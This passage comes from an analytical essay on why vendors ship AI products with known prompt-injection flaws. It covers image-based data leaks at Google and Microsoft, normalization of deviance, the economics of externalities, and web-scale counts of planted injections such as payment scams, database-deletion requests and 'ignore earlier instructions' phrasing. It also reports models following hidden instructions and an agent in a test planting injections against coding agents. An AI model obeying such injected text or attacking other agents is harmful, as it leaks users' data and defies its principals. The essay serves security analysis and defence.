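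That arrangement keeps the most useful attacks from most of the companies that could train on them. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Anthropic's rivals would probably gain most from the Opus attacks, but they received only attacks that had beaten their own models or open models. The organisers had reason to be cautious, since a working attack on a product in use is dangerous to share.

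When a company that builds products on these models, such as Notion or Microsoft, switches to a newer one, its assistant becomes harder to hijack even if no one on the product team has learned why. The gain disappears if the company later chooses a cheaper or less resistant model. Switching models also doesn't close the routes through which data can leak. Copilot Cowork leaked files through external images even with Claude Opus 4.7. The instructions in that attack came from a skill the user had installed, so ranking the user above outside text may have offered little protection.

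## Why do companies ship products with a flaw they know about?

When Copilot Cowork leaked files through outside images in May 2026, Microsoft had known how to close that outlet for almost three years. Four explanations could account for repeats like this, and they predict different things:

- Product teams don't know about the flaw. If so, repeats should become rare inside a company after its first case.
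- They know but have no remedy. If so, repeats should cluster in features that nobody can secure without ruining them, such as a coding agent's shell, and image leaks should stop.
- They know but gain more from shipping. If so, a flaw should stay open, even when the fix is easy, until publicity or an attack makes it costly.
- Knowledge stays with one team. If so, a company should fix one product at a time, and long delays should end soon after the right people hear about the flaw.

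### Repeats inside Google and Microsoft

A company can least plausibly claim ignorance when it has already fixed the same kind of leak elsewhere, as both Google and Microsoft had by October 2023. Most of their later leaks also used images. One in Microsoft 365 Copilot instead used invisible characters to hide private data in clickable links, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024). A second leak from GitHub Copilot Chat exploited how GitHub relays images, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025).

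| Company | Product | Leak reported or made public | Time since the company's first fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Vertex AI | 30 Aug 2023 | First fix, by 19 Oct 2023 | Embrace The Red |
| Google | Bard | 19 Sep 2023 | First fix, by 19 Oct 2023 | Embrace The Red |
| Google | NotebookLM | 4 Dec 2023 | 46 days | Embrace The Red |
| Google | AI Studio | By 7 Aug 2024 | 9 months | Embrace The Red |
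| Google | Antigravity | Nov 2025 | 25 months | Embrace The Red |
| Microsoft | Bing Chat | 8 Apr 2023 | First fix, 15 Jun 2023 | Embrace The Red |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Playground | 24 Jul 2023 | 39 days | Embrace The Red |
| Microsoft | GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 Feb 2024 | 8 months | Embrace The Red |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, links | Aug 2024 | 14 months | The Hacker News |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | Jan 2025 | 19 months | Willison |
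| Microsoft | GitHub Copilot Chat, second leak | Oct 2025 | 27 months | OECD |
| Microsoft | Copilot Cowork | May 2026 | 35 months | Willison |

Azure AI Playground is the most excusable of the later cases, because its team had little time to hear about Bing Chat. Even there, most of the delay came before work on a fix began. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft started developing one 39 days after the report and finished it 12 days later.

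The root cause persists because it has no remedy. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that a company can't solve this problem once and move on. But the lack of a remedy doesn't explain most entries in the table, because both companies had already blocked image leaks with small changes to ordinary code.

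The timing of Google's fixes suggests that reports stalled on their way to product teams. Rehberger thinks the Vertex AI fix was in place within about three weeks, yet the NotebookLM leak was still unfixed after 132 days. The NotebookLM team contacted him only after he published, then fixed the leak within days. AI Studio's quick fix also followed a public post to a Google employee rather than the official report.

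Teams at Google also seem to have had different security standards at the same time. When Embrace The Red criticised Antigravity in November 2025, it listed Google's Gemini CLI among the coding agents with better security and a better record of patching. Antigravity had no approval step for tools connected through MCP. Its team may have inherited Windsurf's habits along with its code.

The delay in fixing GitHub Copilot Chat is harder to blame on poor communication, because GitHub was already tracking the leak when Rehberger reported it, as it confirmed on 6 March 2024. GitHub evidently put other work first, since the fix took up to 102 more days even though Microsoft, its parent company, had already blocked the same route for leaking data in Bing Chat.

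A weakness in Gemini, the model behind many Google products, also suggests that priorities are part of the reason. Rehberger reported, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, that Google's models follow instructions written in invisible characters. By November 2025 Google had not addressed this in the model or in the interface through which products use it, so every product built on Gemini inherited the weakness. Ordinary software can detect the characters, so a fix in the shared interface could have protected many products without each team having to learn about the problem.

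Publishing a flaw both informs the product team and makes inaction more embarrassing, so a quick fix afterward, like NotebookLM's, doesn't show whether the flaw had gone unfixed because of poor communication or low priority. Equally quick fixes after private messages to the product team would point to poor communication, but there are too few public examples to compare.

Google has also fixed a flaw before it became serious. When Rehberger reported the image leak in Colab, the assistant did not yet read notebook contents, which limited what an attacker could do. He warned that Google would probably add this feature, and according to Embrace The Red, Google closed the leak before adding it.

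### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept a risk that its own rules once forbade. Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), based on data from earlier flights, but the launch went ahead in colder weather.

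Vaughan found that the decision followed years of smaller ones. When engineers saw a sign of danger in the joints, NASA would formally acknowledge it, review the evidence, accept the risk and launch. The next time, it would compare the damage with what it had accepted before. NASA's standard for acceptable damage went from conservative in 1977 to very risky by 1986, but no single step looked reckless, and NASA did not realise how far the standard had moved.

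Schneier later applied the idea to computer security in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, having taken it from a pilot's article about a 2014 crash in which the crew of a Gulfstream jet had repeatedly ignored checklists and warning signs. In December 2025 Rehberger applied it to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. They release an agent that trusts unreliable output, nothing terrible happens, and they give the next agent more access. Willison had been worrying about the same thing, and asked whether anyone would care before an injection caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

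The comparison fits some cases better than others. Vaughan described a standard that slipped gradually, but Antigravity lacked basic controls from its first release. Google may have deviated from what its other teams did, but the dates don't suggest a gradual decline. Claude Code is closer to Vaughan's pattern because it moved from asking the user about most commands to letting another model decide whether to run them, though Anthropic published tests to justify the change. Changing a rule after reviewing new evidence is normal engineering, whereas NASA erred by treating each successful flight as proof that the joints were safe.

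Accepting a small known risk for a large benefit can also be reasonable. Suppose a coding agent saves a developer $5,000 worth of time a year, and a successful attack would cost $1 million. The agent is worth using if the chance of a successful attack is below 0.5 per cent a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 a year. People make similar choices when they drive or keep money in an online account. A company that refused to use agents until prompt injection was impossible might never use one.

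Evidence suggests that prompt injection is now unlikely to succeed against some products. Every attack on Claude Code's auto mode failed in a test Anthropic commissioned, as did every attempt in Fernando Irarrázaval's email challenge.

This is a good defence of giving a coding agent a shell, but a poor defence of the image leak, which vendors can fix with little downside. The defence also needs a reliable estimate of the risk, and a year with few attacks is a poor basis for one because attackers wait until an attack is worthwhile. In an April 2026 post on injections found on the web, Google suggests that criminals had left the technique alone partly because it was difficult and because hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out harmful actions. Both reasons weaken as models become more capable.

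Willison had predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026. In August he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

### Who pays for a leak

Accepting a risk is easiest to justify when the person who accepts it would also suffer the loss. A vendor decides whether its assistant loads outside images, but if an attacker uses those images to steal data, the customer suffers the loss. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality.

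Let p be the yearly chance of a theft, L the total loss, s the share of that loss that the vendor bears, and C the yearly cost of a control, including lost sales. The control is worth having overall if:

pL > C

But the vendor gains from it only if:

spL > C

If a flaw has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, and a control that prevents that loss is worth having if it costs $50,000. But if the vendor bears only a tenth of the loss, the same $50,000 saves it only $10,000, so it could rationally leave a known flaw open.

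Publication raises s by linking the loss to the vendor's name. It may also raise p, because attackers learn where to look. These effects would help explain why publication so often led to a quick fix.

A setting can shift some of the responsibility for a flaw from the vendor to the user. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a flaw that the vendor declined to fix. The vendor considered it covered by Workspace Trust, a code editor feature that asks whether the user trusts a project. On this view, anyone who says yes accepts the consequences. The vendor has a point, since no editor can make a hostile project safe to run. But users answer without knowing what a hijacked assistant could do with the project.

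A question like this shifts responsibility fairly only if the user can say no. In the standard version of the editor these tools are built on, users who decline can still do most things. According to Mindgard, Antigravity users had to accept before they could use any of its core functions. The warning covered the risk that an agent might leak or lose data, but Mindgard considered it too narrow because an attacker could gain lasting control of the program.

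Customers can protect themselves, but it takes extra work. Willison (2025) advised Antigravity users to give coding agents only passwords and keys for test accounts with strict spending limits. This would limit the damage from a theft, but every customer would have to reorganise its accounts because of one vendor's product decision.

Competition to launch makes early fixes even less attractive. A vendor that delays a launch by a month immediately loses users and publicity, while the fix prevents an attack that may never happen. Labeling a product as unfinished helps vendors launch sooner. NotebookLM was labeled "experimental" when it leaked data, and Microsoft released Copilot Cowork as a "Frontier" feature, its name for early access. These labels accurately describe the products as immature, but people still put real data into them.

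Researchers had working attacks on Notion's agents within one day of release, on Claude Cowork and Snowflake's Cortex Code within two days, and on Antigravity within about a week. A few days of the same testing before launch would probably have found many of these flaws. Either the vendors did not do this testing, or they found the flaws and launched anyway. Anthropic certainly knew about the flaw in Claude Cowork when it launched the product, because it already had Rehberger's report about its upload service.

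Competition can also improve security. In July 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said this excited him more than its scores on other tests, as quoted by Willison. Laboratories publish attack success rates, so customers can compare models and a laboratory can win business by lowering its rate. Customers have no similar figure for whether a product loads outside images or sends data through a permitted site. This may be one reason models have improved faster than the products built on them.

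### Attacks on the public web

A vendor's decision to ship a known flaw also depends on how many people are attacking. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) gives the fullest count. It is based on a search of about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, which are roughly equivalent to websites.

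They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches, individually or in groups of similar cases, to find text addressed to a machine. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages from only 285 hosts. About one page in 124,000 contained an injection. Two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

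Most of the text did not come from thieves. Site owners had written 78 per cent of the injections, often to annoy or repel the programs that collect their pages for AI companies. The researchers could give one injection several purposes:

| Purpose | Injections | Share of all injections |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
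| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Copying was common, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of cases. About 87 per cent of the injections were invisible to human readers. The injections also lasted. Of the pages an archive had saved a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained one.

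The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small models reading plain text. Removing a page's formatting also removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the passage looks like ordinary content. The lowest rate, 0.2 per cent, was for pages in their raw form, partly because the page was too long for the model to handle in about a quarter of those runs. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

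Khodayari and colleagues conclude that web injection is "not yet a dominant threat", and they describe their count as a minimum. A keyword search misses disguised text, most other languages and words inside images. It also misses pages that show an injection only to AI visitors, as Ayush Paul's attack on Claude did, according to Willison. The study tested summaries, so it does not show how often an agent with access to email or payments would act on injected instructions.

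In its own scan of Common Crawl, Google found a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finished loading. Google found few attempts at data theft and no significant number that used the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. But malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the absolute size of the increase is unknown. At that pace the number would triple in a year, though a single three-month change is little basis for a forecast.

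Unit 42, the threat research group at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases in March 2026 and graded each by what its author seemed to want. It rated three critical, five high, two medium and two low. Four were attempts to make an agent spend money, including one request for a $5,000 payment. At the other extreme, a page carried instructions for AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

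Grades based on intent can make a threat look worse than it is. One case graded critical was a hidden request to delete a database, which could do harm only if an agent had access to a database and obeyed. Google found similar commands and thought they were unlikely to work. Unit 42 also described a page, first reported in December 2025, that made 24 hidden attempts to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a reviewer in actual use. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such pages, but its examples come from real websites.

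Attackers have since put more effort into bringing agents to their pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler. One imitated software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. Both manipulated search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. The magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that another firm, Forcepoint, found ten injections whose goals included fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. These findings are good evidence of criminal interest, but a planted instruction shows only that someone attempted an attack, not that it worked.

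AI agents may also reduce the effort attacks take by writing the injections themselves. During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent targeted coding agents by hiding an injection in a bug report on a real software project. Willison quotes the institute as saying that, to the best of its knowledge, no real-world harm resulted.

Confirmed losses from prompt injection are much harder to find than attempts. The compromise of Cline is one of the clearest cases, and its damage was limited. The Instagram hijackings affected more people but probably did not involve prompt injection. Losses on this scale give a large vendor little financial reason to delay a launch. Prompt injection has not yet caused a run of costly breaches like those that pushed web developers to deal with SQL injection.

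Some losses may also have gone unnoticed. When an assistant leaks data through an image, the victim sees an ordinary reply, and the request carrying the data goes out among the browser's other requests. If a competitor later wins a contract or a criminal guesses a password, the victim has little reason to suspect a document that an assistant summarised months before.
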